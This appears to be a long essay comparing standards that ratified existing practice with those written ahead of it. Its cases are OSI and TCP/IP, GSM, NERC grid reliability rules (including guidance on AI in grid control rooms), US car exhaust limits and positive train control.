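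Carl Cargill, who worked on computing standards for many years, puts more weight on the technology. In *Why Standardization Efforts Fail* he describes OSI as a revolutionary change to existing practice, highly complex and hard to implement correctly. The first products came out without adequate test suites or reference implementations (working examples that makers can check their own versions against), and they had severe trouble connecting to one another. Of the explanations for OSI's failure, this one is most closely tied to the standard being written before it was in use. If several organisations had been running OSI before the text was final, they would probably have found these problems.

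OSI's cost was a separate disadvantage from the order in which it was drafted, since ISO could have kept that order and given the documents away. A firm that wanted to build OSI products had to buy the standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time, whereas it could implement the Internet protocols for free. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that a computing manager had to choose between something free that he only had to load and something more complete but expensive.

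American government money also protected the Internet's designers from the commercial and diplomatic quarrels that slowed OSI. According to Andrew Sullivan's summary of Russell's later book, quoted in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026), the Internet's engineers had only one customer to satisfy, and OSI was in an important sense more open than the Internet. The account of OSI as a closed bureaucracy beaten by an open community is therefore at least partly backwards.

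TCP/IP also had a head start. In a reply to *OSI*, the engineer Noel Chiappa (2013) argues that Russell's account focuses too much on the standards process and too little on the number of people already using TCP/IP. New users had a reason to join the larger network because it let them reach more people. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) also describes the role of start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco, which sold equipment to large organisations. These customers' demand for connections was growing fast, and they wanted equipment that worked that year.

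TCP/IP's head start followed from the order of drafting, since people can't start using a protocol that a committee hasn't finished. The price of the OSI documents and the American subsidy for TCP/IP were unrelated to that order. We can't tell from a single contest how much each factor mattered. If the OSI documents had been free and OSI had been generously funded, it might have done much better, or it might still have come too late.

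Some parts of OSI lasted. Web browsers check a site's identity using a certificate in the X.509 format, which came out of the OSI work on electronic directories. Cargill also reports a belief in the industry that it learned how to design and standardise protocols from OSI.

### Rough consensus and running code

In his earlier article, *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006), Russell credits David Clark with coining the Internet engineers' best-known motto in 1992. "Rough consensus" means that a working group goes ahead once it broadly agrees, without holding a formal vote or satisfying every objector. "Running code" means that a working program counts for more than an argument about how one might work.

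The motto dates from 1992, when the Internet's engineers revolted against some of its leaders. The Internet was going to run out of addresses, and in July those leaders recommended that it consider an OSI protocol as a replacement for IP. The engineers protested and removed them. Russell takes this as prejudice against anything from OSI. Dave Crocker (2013), who sat on the IETF's steering group in 1992, calls that a gross mischaracterisation in a reply to *OSI*. In his account, the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance against several others, and people were angry that the leaders had picked it before the engineers had finished comparing them. If he is right, the CCITT might have recognised the engineers' complaint.

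The formal rule is a few months older than the motto. It was in RFC 1310, the Internet's process document of March 1992, and the IETF kept it in RFC 2026, the 1996 version. (RFCs, or Requests for Comments, are the numbered series in which the Internet's standards appear.) An Internet Standard must have "multiple, independent, and interoperable implementations" and substantial operational experience. Independence matters because it tests the document's wording. Two teams write their programs from the document, without sharing code, and then connect them. If the programs fail to work together, the fault may lie in the wording, which a single team is unlikely to notice because it already knows what it meant.

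RFC 2026 defined three levels of standard. Linuxtopia's *When the Unix community merged with the culture of Internet* explains that a document could rise from the lowest level, Proposed Standard, to the middle one, Draft Standard, once it had at least two independent implementations. In 2011, RFC 6410 merged the upper two levels and kept the requirement for two implementations. The IETF's *The Internet Standards Process*, a draft from 2026 that would replace both RFCs, went through several versions, and a later one keeps the wording about independent implementations.

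The rule is looser than the motto suggests. A Proposed Standard does not need any implementation, although the IETF's steering group can require one for a protocol that affects the core of the Internet, and companies commonly build products from Proposed Standards without waiting for them to reach the next level. The IETF has also written standards well ahead of use. In the mid-1990s it defined IPv6, the replacement for IP that it chose after the revolt, but by 2013 IPv6 carried only about 1 per cent of Internet traffic. Its use has grown a great deal since.

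Running code does not guarantee that anyone will want a standard either. Mark Nottingham, who has long worked on web standards, says in *There Are No Standards Police* (2024) that for every success such as TCP there are hundreds of published specifications that never caught on. He regards voluntary adoption as the real test, because it lets a bad standard fail without doing much harm. If governments make a standard compulsory too early, they remove that test, and the committee has to get the standard right the first time. GOSIP fits his argument fairly well. Nottingham does not object to legal requirements, and thinks they can prompt firms to cooperate when they otherwise would not. But he wants those requirements kept separate from any particular standard, so that the standard can still fail.

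### A standard too early and a standard too late

OSI was part of a wider move towards anticipatory standards in the 1980s. ISO and IEC also wrote a framework for an "information resource dictionary system". A data dictionary is a catalogue of an organisation's own data. It might record that a field called "cust_no" in one database holds the same customer numbers as a field called "client" in another. Firms were buying these catalogues from several makers, and a common framework would in principle have let them exchange entries. Byrne and Golder, who studied the framework's spread, explain that standards bodies moved early in the hope of preventing a poor product from becoming the standard simply because it had sold first. The hope was reasonable, but few organisations took up the framework, so it could not steer the market.

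Standards can also fail because they come too late. Cargill's example is ECMA-234, from the computer industry association Ecma. Starting in about 1993, engineers used reverse engineering to work out how programs communicated with Windows 3, Microsoft's operating system, and wrote the results up as a standard. The main sponsor was Sun Microsystems, a competitor that wanted to open the system up to other firms. The practice described in the standard was probably among the most widely used in computing, but Ecma published the text in December 1995, when Microsoft was already selling Windows 95, and almost nobody wanted it. Intellectual property claims were also unresolved.

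ECMA-234 ratified an established practice and failed anyway. Many cases like it would count against the claim under test. Cargill thinks neither early nor late standardization is satisfactory. People who write a standard early may be solving the wrong problem, while those who write one late must either copy the existing product's mistakes or break every system that relies on them.

### GSM and the Paris trials

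GSM is the clearest success for the opposite approach. In 1982 the European telephone administrations set up a committee, the Groupe Spécial Mobile, to design one mobile telephone system for the whole of western Europe. Several countries had incompatible analogue networks, so a car telephone from one country was often useless in the next. The committee chose a digital system, although no digital mobile network existed anywhere yet.

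Some of what GSM needed was already in daily use. The Nordic countries had run a shared analogue system, NMT, since the early 1980s, and its engineers knew how to divide a country into radio cells and hand a call from one cell to the next as the caller moved. The radio link was new. It had to carry digitised speech to a moving vehicle while echoes from buildings arrived a few millionths of a second late and blurred the signal. Firms and laboratories had competing ideas for this, and nobody had the experience to choose between them.

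Late in 1986, the committee arranged trials in Paris of eight prototype radio systems from several countries, testing them under common conditions in the laboratory and on the road. The main technical choice was between wideband designs, in which many calls share one broad radio channel, and narrowband designs, in which a few calls share a narrower one. The committee compared how many calls each system could fit into the available frequencies, how the speech sounded, and what the equipment was likely to cost. Early in 1987 it chose a narrowband system with eight calls to a channel. France and Germany had backed a wideband design, and their ministers had to be persuaded to accept the decision that spring. The final specification combined features from several prototypes.

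The committee chose the speech-coding method in a similar way. Fomin, Keil and Lyytinen (2008), in *Theorizing about Standardization*, point out that there were several candidates, and that proposals were often replies to earlier ones or attempts to change the judging criteria. The decision was still political despite the technical comparison, but the participants had to argue about measurements that everyone could see.

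In September 1987, operators from thirteen countries signed an agreement to build GSM networks and open them in 1991. A Finnish company opened the first in July 1991, and others followed in 1992. GSM had a billion users by 2004.

The Paris prototypes were trials that nobody would have sold a telephone service on, so they were not existing practice under the definitions used for these cases. The radio link at the centre of GSM was therefore an invention, and GSM is an exception to the claim that successful standards ratify what people already do. Ho and O'Sullivan's description of GSM as a mixture is fair for the whole system, because cells and handovers had been in use for years.

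The trials supplied some of what makes practice credible, because they compared rival methods side by side and let people who had not built the winner check the results. In a few months, the committee deliberately produced some of the kind of evidence that Hartford had gathered over two decades of boiler inspections. It got no evidence about ordinary use, such as how the equipment would age or what customers would do with it. Engineers learned those things after 1991 and revised the standard.

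The Paris trials were not the only reason GSM succeeded where OSI failed, and other differences may each have mattered more. Both were the work of large international committees with government support, and the GSM specifications ran to thousands of pages, so neither politics nor complexity can explain the different outcomes. But GSM's future operators had promised to build it and European governments reserved the same frequencies for it, whereas GOSIP only governed what agencies bought. GSM also had no digital rival with users in Europe, while OSI had to compete with TCP/IP.

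Trials like these can also miss faults that take years to cause a failure. Poor speech quality or a lost signal shows up within minutes, so a few months were enough to rank eight radio systems. The boiler that exploded in Brockton in 1905, however, had been in service for about fifteen years and had passed an inspection three months earlier.

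## Electricity grid reliability rules, and AI in the control room

Power companies in North America ran their shared grid under voluntary rules for almost forty years before the rules became law in 2007. The engineers who rewrote them for enforcement tried to change as little as possible, so the grid is a clearer example of a ratifying standard than the boiler code. But writing down good practice does not make people follow it. The 2003 blackout happened partly because several companies had broken existing industry rules.

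### Why one company's mistake reaches its neighbours

In an interconnected grid, power flowing from a power station to a city divides among all the available paths, and nobody chooses which line it takes. Suppose two identical lines link two regions, and each can safely carry 1,000 megawatts and is carrying 600. If one fails, the other suddenly has to carry 1,200. It heats up, stretches and sags, perhaps into a tree, and automatic switches then disconnect it too. Its load moves to other lines, which may belong to other companies, and the failure can cross several states in minutes. The main defence is to run the grid at all times so that it can survive the loss of its most important single line or generator. Engineers call such a loss a contingency.

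### Voluntary rules and the blackout of 2003

Utilities founded the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) in 1968, three years after a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Through it, they agreed on operating policies, such as how much spare generating capacity to keep and how heavily to load a line. Companies had good reason to comply because each depended on the others, but NERC could not fine those that didn't.

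On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, three high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees in less than an hour. A software fault had silenced the control room alarms at FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the lines, and its operators took more than an hour to notice. The power failure then spread to eight states and Ontario. It affected about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, according to *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System*, a 2007 order from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

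The two governments set up a joint inquiry. Its final report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004), concluded that companies could have prevented the blackout. The investigators found that several organisations had violated NERC's policies and that some of the policies needed correcting. Both the policies and their enforcement had therefore failed, but the report's first recommendation was for mandatory rules with substantial penalties.

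NERC's policies came close to credible practice, because many companies had used them for decades and outsiders could study the results when something went wrong. The weak point was the record of who complied. In February 2004, NERC's board told its managers to give it a detailed report of all violations before each meeting (NERC, 2004), which suggests that it had not been getting one routinely.

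### Translating the policies into Version 0

NERC then turned its operating policies and planning standards into a single set of enforceable rules, called Version 0. It released the first draft for comment in July 2004, and its board adopted the final text on 8 February 2005. NERC's *Implementation Plan Version 0 Reliability Standards* (2004) describes the new text as generally a translation and clarification of existing policy, which is why the drafters could work this quickly. FERC noted at the time that more than 90 per cent of the industry votes were in favour.

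NERC's *Consideration of Comments Submitted With 1st Ballot of Version 0 Reliability Standards* (2004) preserves the old wording of the rule on overloaded lines, and NERC's *Translation of Operating Policies* has the first draft of the new wording.

| | Old operating policy | Version 0, first draft |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | After an event that breaks an "operating security limit" | After an event that breaks an "interconnected reliability operating limit" |
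| Who must act | The "control area" | The "transmission operator" |
| Deadline | As soon as possible, and within 30 minutes | As soon as possible, and within 30 minutes |

The deadline stayed the same. The new name for the limit refers to limits whose breach could spread trouble beyond one company. The change in who must act mattered more. A control area had usually been a single utility that owned and ran both the power stations and the lines. By 2004 many utilities had split into separate businesses, and an inspector needed to know which of them was responsible for a breach.

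The draft also graded violations by size and duration. Suppose a line with a limit of 1,000 megawatts carries 1,080, which is 8 per cent too much. The violation is at level 2 of 4 if the operator takes 33 minutes to fix it, and at level 3 if the operator takes 46 minutes. An excess of more than 25 per cent is a level 4 violation once the 30 minutes are up.

Another rule requires an area that suddenly loses a large generator to get supply and demand back in balance within 15 minutes. The drafters said they had changed only the name of the responsible party. For an area that was in balance beforehand, the score is the power lost minus the remaining shortfall, divided by the power lost. If an area loses 800 megawatts and the closest it gets to balance in 15 minutes is 40 megawatts short, it scores (800 − 40) ÷ 800, or 95 per cent, and fails, because the pass mark is 100. This is a performance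 requirement, so the replacement power can come from other generators, from customers who have agreed to switch off, or from neighbours.

Even a faithful translation forced the drafters to settle questions that the old policies had left open. One commenter, Robert Blohm, pointed out that the old 30-minute rule came with a diagram, which he read as excusing operators from preparing for a second failure during the half hour. The drafters replied that the diagram was only an illustration and that the 30 minutes were never a grace period. On another rule, experts could not agree whether an exemption from some paperwork covered emergency power sales of "60 minutes or less" or only those of less than 60 minutes. This mattered if operators commonly arranged such sales for exactly an hour. Such vagueness is tolerable in a voluntary rule but causes trouble once a breach can lead to a fine.

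NERC also removed several unfinished planning standards, some of which commenters had called "show stoppers" that could sink the whole package, and aimed to have replacements ready by May 2005. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells and transmits power in the Pacific Northwest, objected that investigators had listed some of these standards among the possible violations behind the 2003 blackout. The old planning text had required companies to have the system "planned, designed and constructed" to a certain level, while the new text said only "planned". NERC explained that no existing rule had actually required anyone to build anything.

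Version 0 therefore contained the part of existing practice that the industry was ready to be held accountable for. This supports the claim that successful standards ratify practice, but working that way also delayed some of the rules most relevant to the disaster.

### What the law added

The standards gained legal force in steps. The day after NERC's board adopted Version 0, FERC announced that the "Good Utility Practice" it already required in companies' transmission tariffs included following the new standards, according to ElectricNet's *Commission Supplements Reliability Policy Statement To Affirm Compliance With Revised NERC Standards* (2005). This tied the standards to contracts before Congress had acted.

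The Energy Policy Act followed on 8 August 2005. It required FERC to certify one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards, and FERC chose NERC. NERC drafts the standards and submits them to FERC for approval. FERC can send a standard back or order NERC to address a particular problem, but it must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise. FERC has also said that a standard must do more than record the "lowest common denominator" of industry agreement.

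In March 2007, in Order 693, FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted and held back the other 24 until it had more information. It also told NERC to make significant improvements to 56 of the 83. It approved flawed standards because companies were already following most of them voluntarily, and rejecting them would have left nothing in force while NERC revised them.

The order replaced voluntary compliance with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. NERC and its regional bodies audit companies against the standards, and each standard has to identify who must comply. NERC's *Version 0 Reliability Standards Matrix of Requirements by Responsible Entities* (2006), a spreadsheet from the transition, lists a risk rating and a responsible party for each rule.

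It is hard to measure how much the mandatory rules have helped. No North American blackout since 2003 has matched that year's, but this is weak evidence that the rules work, because very large blackouts were rare before then too. The rules have not ended cascading failures, and in September 2011 a technician's mistake at an Arizona substation set off a blackout that reached San Diego and part of Mexico.

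### Cyber security standards

The industry had much less experience protecting the computers that run the grid. Operators had dealt with overloaded lines for generations, and lines overheat today for the same reasons they did in 1968. Deliberate attacks on control systems were a newer problem, and attackers change their methods.

NERC adopted a temporary cyber standard in 2003 and sent FERC eight permanent ones, numbered CIP-002 to CIP-009, in August 2006. FERC handled them separately from Order 693 and approved them in January 2008, while ordering changes. It approved a second version in 2009, a third in 2010, a fourth in 2012 and a fifth in November 2013. The fourth never took effect because the fifth replaced it first. FERC had approved five versions in under six years, and NERC has kept revising the standards since.

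Much of the rewriting concerned which equipment the standards covered. The early versions let each company decide which of its assets were critical, and in 2009 NERC's head of security complained that most generating companies had reported no critical assets. Later versions replaced the companies' judgment with fixed criteria. A standard that ratifies existing practice seldom has this problem, because people who already follow the practice know what they apply it to.

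The number of versions exaggerates the contrast, because FERC also wanted changes to most of the operating standards. The 30-minute limit has survived those revisions, but the cyber drafters had to change their basic approach to scope. Some of the rewriting of the cyber standards would have happened anyway, because a defence that works against this year's attackers may not work against next year's.

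### Office controls for physical hazards

One complaint about cyber rules in general is that they come from IT rather than from the computing that runs physical systems. Jablonski, Wells and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the IT Checklist*, using 292 US federal policy documents from 2000 to 2025. They started with a Defense Department chart of cyber security policies, added guidance for the sixteen sectors the government classes as critical infrastructure, and filtered the documents by keywords such as "safety" and "resilience".

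They coded each document by the type of demand it made, such as paperwork, a checklist of controls, incident reporting or an engineering constraint. They also coded whether the demand concerned preparing for an attack, withstanding it, recovering from it or adapting afterwards, and whether it applied to office computing or to systems that control physical equipment. Where a rule only told companies to follow another standard, they coded that standard instead.

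They counted 125 demands for physical systems, of which 68 concerned preparation, 46 withstanding an attack, 8 recovery and 3 adaptation. Forty of the 46 demands on withstanding an attack cited an outside standard. Twenty-eight cited general office-computing catalogues such as NIST's SP 800-53, which covers audit logs, passwords and similar controls, and only 12 cited engineering standards written for industrial or maritime systems. Seven of the 8 recovery demands were about reporting the incident and coordinating the response, and none required a machine to be able to reach a safe state by itself.

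Security measures that suit office computers can be dangerous in control systems. Locking an account after three wrong passwords is sensible for e-mail, but it could shut an operator out of a control system in an emergency. Encryption takes time, and some control loops can tolerate a delay of less than a tenth of a second. Jablonski and colleagues argue that a company should be able to trace each digital control to the physical accident it prevents. They also want operators to write assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system will stay safe, and to keep mechanical backups that work without computers.

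The study's researchers chose and coded the documents themselves, and their starting point skews the collection towards defence. They counted what the rules require, which may differ from what operators do. Some of their judgments are also debatable. For example, they consider a proposed federal railway rule a step backwards because it would replace a specific requirement for separate networks with a broader, performance-based programme. But a performance requirement can be strict if someone checks the result.

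Their main finding is still plausible, and the grid's rules help explain it. NERC's operating standards start from a physical danger, such as the loss of a line, and specify the state the system must be in afterwards. Engineers could write them that way because they had dealt with such dangers for decades. Cyber regulators had no comparable record for physical systems, but they did have well-developed controls for offices.

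### AI in grid operation and industrial control

Companies have used statistical models in industrial plants for many years, and power companies use them to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, is now spreading through the same systems. The fullest official account is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 3 December 2025 with the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from six other countries. "Operational technology" means the computers that run physical equipment.

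CISA sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the equipment. Some controllers run small pre-trained models that detect unusual behaviour or balance loads. In control rooms, models monitor incoming data for early signs of a fault and recommend actions to operators. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are mostly used in business offices. The list includes both established and potential uses, so it does not show how common any of them are. Some equipment makers already build AI into their devices, including models that predict changes in grid frequency.

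CISA thinks large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings. It advises operators to ask first whether an established tool would do the job, to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person can step in, and to set thresholds for returning the plant to conventional automation or manual control.

It also recommends that operators compare false alarms with real ones. Suppose a company has 1,000 generators and 10 are about to fail. A model that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the healthy ones will raise about 59 alarms, of which only 9 are real. Staff who get mostly false alarms soon stop believing them.

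Most of this advice comes from existing practice for the equipment around the model, such as testing new software away from the live plant and sending data out of the control network without letting outsiders in. Much less is known about how to show that the model itself is reliable. CISA calls it an open question whether current methods for explaining a model's decisions would be good enough for industrial use.

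Keeping a person in charge is also difficult in practice. FirstEnergy had people in charge in 2003, but they got no warning on their screens. CISA recommends training staff to check a model against other evidence, such as separate sensors, and warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand. Without that skill, they could not use the manual fallback.

None of this guidance is binding, though the agencies "encourage" operators to follow it. NERC's main publication on the subject, a 2024 white paper on machine learning in real-time operations, is also only advice, and as of October 2026 FERC does not appear to have approved any reliability standard specifically for AI. International standards offer little help so far. CISA says they mostly suit office computing, and Jablonski and colleagues make the same complaint about cyber rules. In ANSI's *Standardizing AI Risk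 Assessments for Critical Infrastructure*, an industrial security specialist who helps write such standards finds that no single standard yet covers AI risk in these systems from end to end. ISO and IEC are drafting a specification for AI in functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its controls responding correctly to a fault.

The existing grid rules apply to companies that use AI. If a model gives bad advice and a line stays overloaded for 40 minutes, the transmission operator has broken the 30-minute rule, just as if a person had made the mistake. The cyber standards also cover software on the control computers they protect, whether or not it uses AI. Grid companies therefore have a strong reason to be careful with AI. But compliance with the 30-minute rule depends on what happens to the line, and the rule gives companies and their auditors no way to find out beforehand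 whether a model will fail in conditions that are new to it.

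## Car exhaust limits and automatic train control, where law came first

Most grid companies were already following their rules when Congress made them compulsory, but in 1970 and 2008 Congress ordered two other industries to do things that hardly any of their members did in ordinary business. Carmakers had to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by about 90 per cent, and railways had to install a system that stops a train when its driver fails to. Both industries missed their deadlines by years, but most of what Congress required is now routine. These are the strongest cases against the claim that successful rules are based on existing practice.

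### California waits for the carmakers

In 1951 Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist in California, showed that car exhaust was a major cause of the smog over Los Angeles. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a report for the US Department of Transportation, traces the search for a remedy. The carmakers formed a joint research committee, and in 1957 its engineers reported that a catalytic converter was the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) from exhaust, but warned readers not to expect one on a car soon.

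A catalytic converter is a can in the exhaust system, filled with ceramic thinly coated with platinum or a similar metal. Hot exhaust flows over the metal, which speeds up reactions that would otherwise hardly happen. With enough oxygen, hydrocarbons turn into water and carbon dioxide, and poisonous carbon monoxide turns into carbon dioxide. The reactions do not use up the metal, but lead coats it and stops it working. Petrol commonly contained lead at the time.

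At first, California could require exhaust controls only after it had certified, under a 1963 law, that practical ones were available at a reasonable cost. The state wanted at least two devices, so that no inventor would have a monopoly. Miller and Solomon (2009), in *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations*, call this approach "technology-following". In March 1964 the carmakers told the state that they could not fit controls before the 1967 models. In June California certified four devices, three of them converters, all from independent firms. By August the carmakers had found that they could fit controls to the 1966 models, using their own changes to carburettors and ignition timing. They used none of the certified devices, and many of the independent developers left the field.

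The requirement began only once two devices existed, which gave carmakers a reason to keep quiet about any control they had developed. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association for conspiring since 1953 to hold back pollution controls. The case was settled that October, and the settlement barred them from exchanging unpublished technical information about those controls. A settlement does not prove the charge, and Miller and Solomon work for an association of state air-quality agencies, which has an interest in strict limits. But within five months, as soon as competitors had something to sell, the carmakers moved their earliest possible date forward by a year. A regulator who waits for a working practice may be letting the regulated firms decide when one will exist.

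### The limits of 1970

Senator Edmund Muskie, the main sponsor of the Clean Air Act amendments, argued that Congress should set the limits that public health required, even if that meant asking industry for "what seems to be impossible at the present time". The December 1970 law required 1975 models to emit at least 90 per cent less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than the 1970 rules allowed, and 1976 models to make a similar cut in nitrogen oxides, which also cause smog. As the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) notes, no technology existed to meet these limits, and the law left the method open. Lee Iacocca of Ford said the bill could stop car production, according to *Clean Air Act of 1970* by the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site that collects such warnings.

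In 1971 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the limits, in grams of pollutant per mile driven, together with the test to check them. Engineers run a car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of driving, collect the exhaust and measure each pollutant. The car must stay within the limits for 50,000 miles. The table combines figures from Dexter and the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973).

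| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limits, 1974 models | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits, 1975 models | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits, 1975 models in California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original limits for 1975 and 1976 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.40 |
| Volvo test cars, 1976 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.17 |

### One car in five hundred

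Congress had allowed the EPA to suspend the limits for one year if the carmakers had tried in good faith and effective technology was not available. Volvo applied in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors followed. The EPA gathered results, some by subpoena, from 500 test cars run by carmakers and their suppliers. Only one car met the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits, and none had been driven the full 50,000 miles.

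William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused the suspension that May because his staff predicted that the cars could pass by 1975. They multiplied a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor" to estimate its emissions at 50,000. Suppose a car emits 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons at 4,000 miles. With a factor of 2.5, the figure the National Academy of Sciences had used, it will emit 0.75 grams and fail. For Ford's cars the EPA used an average factor of 0.80, which gives 0.24 grams, and the car passes easily. The EPA had not explained why emissions would fall as a car aged.

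The four American companies sued, and in February 1973 the D.C. Circuit appeals court sent the decision back to the EPA in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*. The court accepted that the agency could rely on predictions, but required it to show that its method was reliable. The judges also weighed a needless suspension, which would make the air somewhat dirtier for one year, against a mistaken refusal, which could shut down an industry on which about one American job in seven depended.

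An EPA official argued that a mistaken refusal was the safer error because the agency could always relax the limits later. The court replied that relaxing them late would hurt whichever company had prepared best. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and if the EPA loosened the limits after Ford had retooled, Ford would be selling cars that performed worse than its competitors'.

The technology improved during the litigation. Engelhard, a catalyst maker, announced in 1972 that one of its converters had met the 1975 limits for 50,000 miles. Ford, which had already ordered converters from Engelhard, objected that the test had used lead-free petrol and a special oil that motorists would not be able to buy in 1975, and had not followed the official driving pattern. In December the EPA certified that a four-cylinder Honda engine met the 1975 limits without a converter. Its cylinders held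 a fuel-rich mixture at the top and a weaker one below, so the fuel burned more completely.

Ruckelshaus held new hearings and granted the suspension in April 1973. By then six General Motors cars had finished the 50,000 miles, and three met the limits. He thought models that made up 66 per cent of sales would almost certainly pass. His main worry was production, because carmakers would need about ten million converters in the first year and were building the factories without their usual trials. Two suppliers agreed that there might be trouble, and he gave their evidence weight because a delay would cost them sales. He therefore set limits for California, which had about a tenth of national sales, that were strict enough that he expected every passenger car there to need a converter. Elsewhere he expected most models to meet the limits without one.

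### The 1975 models and after

The carmakers went much further than he had expected. General Motors fitted converters to all its 1975 cars, Chrysler to 75 per cent, Ford to 70 per cent and American Motors to a third. General Motors had invested heavily in converters and told Congress that they would save enough fuel to repay their $150 price, since engineers no longer had to sacrifice efficiency to reduce the engine's emissions. Under the same law, the EPA required drivers to use unleaded petrol in cars with converters, as *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* records. Less than five years after Congress acted, the industry met the interim limits, which were about 83 per cent below the level of uncontrolled cars.

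The original limits took longer. In 1975 the EPA put them off again over fears, later proved groundless, that converters would give off dangerous amounts of sulphates. That June, President Ford asked Congress to keep the current limits until 1981, according to the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975).

The limit on nitrogen oxides was the hardest to meet. An ordinary converter makes pollutants harmless by adding oxygen, but nitrogen oxides have to lose it. A "three-way" converter, which contains rhodium as well as platinum, can do both if the engine burns about 14.5 parts of air to one of fuel. More air lets nitrogen oxides through, and more fuel lets the other two pollutants through. A General Motors vice-president called the device "a theoretical possibility" in early 1975. In June 1976 California published results for four Volvos fitted with three-way converters. An oxygen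 sensor in the exhaust, made by the German firm Bosch, let a computer keep correcting the fuel supply. The Volvos beat all three original limits, even after an allowance for 50,000 miles of wear, and used less fuel than the model Volvo sold in other states.

Critics pointed out that the sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles and that nobody had shown the system would work on larger engines. Congress compromised in 1977. It kept the original limits on hydrocarbons, starting with 1980 models, and on carbon monoxide, starting a year or two later, but it allowed 1.0 gram of nitrogen oxides instead of 0.4. The 0.4 limit reached cars nationwide only with the 1994 models, after Congress amended the law again in 1990.

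*Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011) examined patents on emission controls and found that both carmakers and their suppliers innovated in response to the limits set between 1970 and 1998. Patents cannot show what would have happened without the law, but California's experience in 1964 suggests that innovation would have been slower. Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) reports that today's cars are 99 per cent cleaner than those of 1970, though later and stricter limits account for part of the improvement.

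### Automatic train control after Chatsworth

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train whose driver had been sending text messages passed a red signal in Chatsworth, a district of Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. Within five weeks Congress passed a law requiring railways to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or certain poisonous gases.

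METRO Magazine's *FRA Announces Full Implementation of PTC on U.S. Railroads* (2020) lists four kinds of accident that positive train control (PTC) should prevent: collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering a section of track where people are working, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position against a stored map of the line. It receives the state of signals and switches by radio, along with any temporary speed limits, and continually calculates the distance the train needs to stop or slow down. When the train is running out of room to brake, the computer warns the driver, and if the driver does nothing, it applies the brakes.

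Some American lines had used simpler automatic stops since the 1920s. By 2008, Amtrak, the national passenger railway, already used a system with most of the required functions on parts of its line between Washington and Boston, and the freight railway BNSF had been trying another. Amtrak's system was existing practice on a small scale, but the industry lacked a system that would work across the whole network.

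Locomotives in the United States routinely run on other companies' tracks, so every railway's locomotives had to work with every other railway's signals. The largest freight companies agreed on common specifications and then had to build equipment to match them. The railways also needed radio frequencies. The big freight companies bought a block of them together, but commuter lines often had trouble getting frequencies in crowded cities. In 2013 the federal communications regulator held up thousands of radio masts while it worked out how to review their effect on historic and tribal sites.

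The braking software was another problem. Suppose a freight train is running at 50 miles per hour and its brakes slow it by a third of a mile per hour each second. It needs 150 seconds and just over a mile to stop. With a heavier load that cuts the rate to a quarter of a mile per hour each second, it needs 200 seconds and about 1.4 miles. Software set for the first rate would let the heavier train overrun by about a third of a mile. But software set for the slowest braking rate would make all trains brake early, and the line would carry fewer of them.

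By 2015 most railways were far from ready. Several said they would stop passenger trains and some freight from 1 January 2016 rather than break the law, and in October Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018. Railways that met certain conditions could have until the end of 2020. For example, the U.S. Department of Transportation required each of the largest railways to have the system working, or in approved trials on trains in normal service, on most of the territory or route miles that needed it. Around the 2018 deadline, only four railways had reported that they were finished. The law covered 41, including 28 commuter lines, according to AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines*.

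On 29 December 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was running on all 57,536 route miles where it was required. The freight railways estimated that they had spent more than $11 billion, and commuter lines spent roughly $4 billion.

People died because of the delay. In May 2015 an Amtrak train entered a curve in Philadelphia at about twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight people, on a stretch where Amtrak had not yet switched on its train control system. Insurance Journal's *Administration Says Railroads Have Met Safety Technology Deadline* (2020) reports that, according to the National Transportation Safety Board, the technology could have prevented numerous fatal crashes. But such crashes are rare, and when the government wrote the detailed rule in 2010, it estimated the costs at around twenty times the safety benefits. The law forced the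 industry to build the system, but the same money might have saved more lives elsewhere.

### Couplers and brakes in 1893

Congress had once before ordered railways to adopt a safety technology across the whole network, but only after the railways had tried it. In the 1870s, railway workers commonly joined freight cars by standing between them and dropping a pin through an iron link, and many lost fingers or were crushed. To slow the train, men climbed along the roofs and turned a brake wheel on each car.

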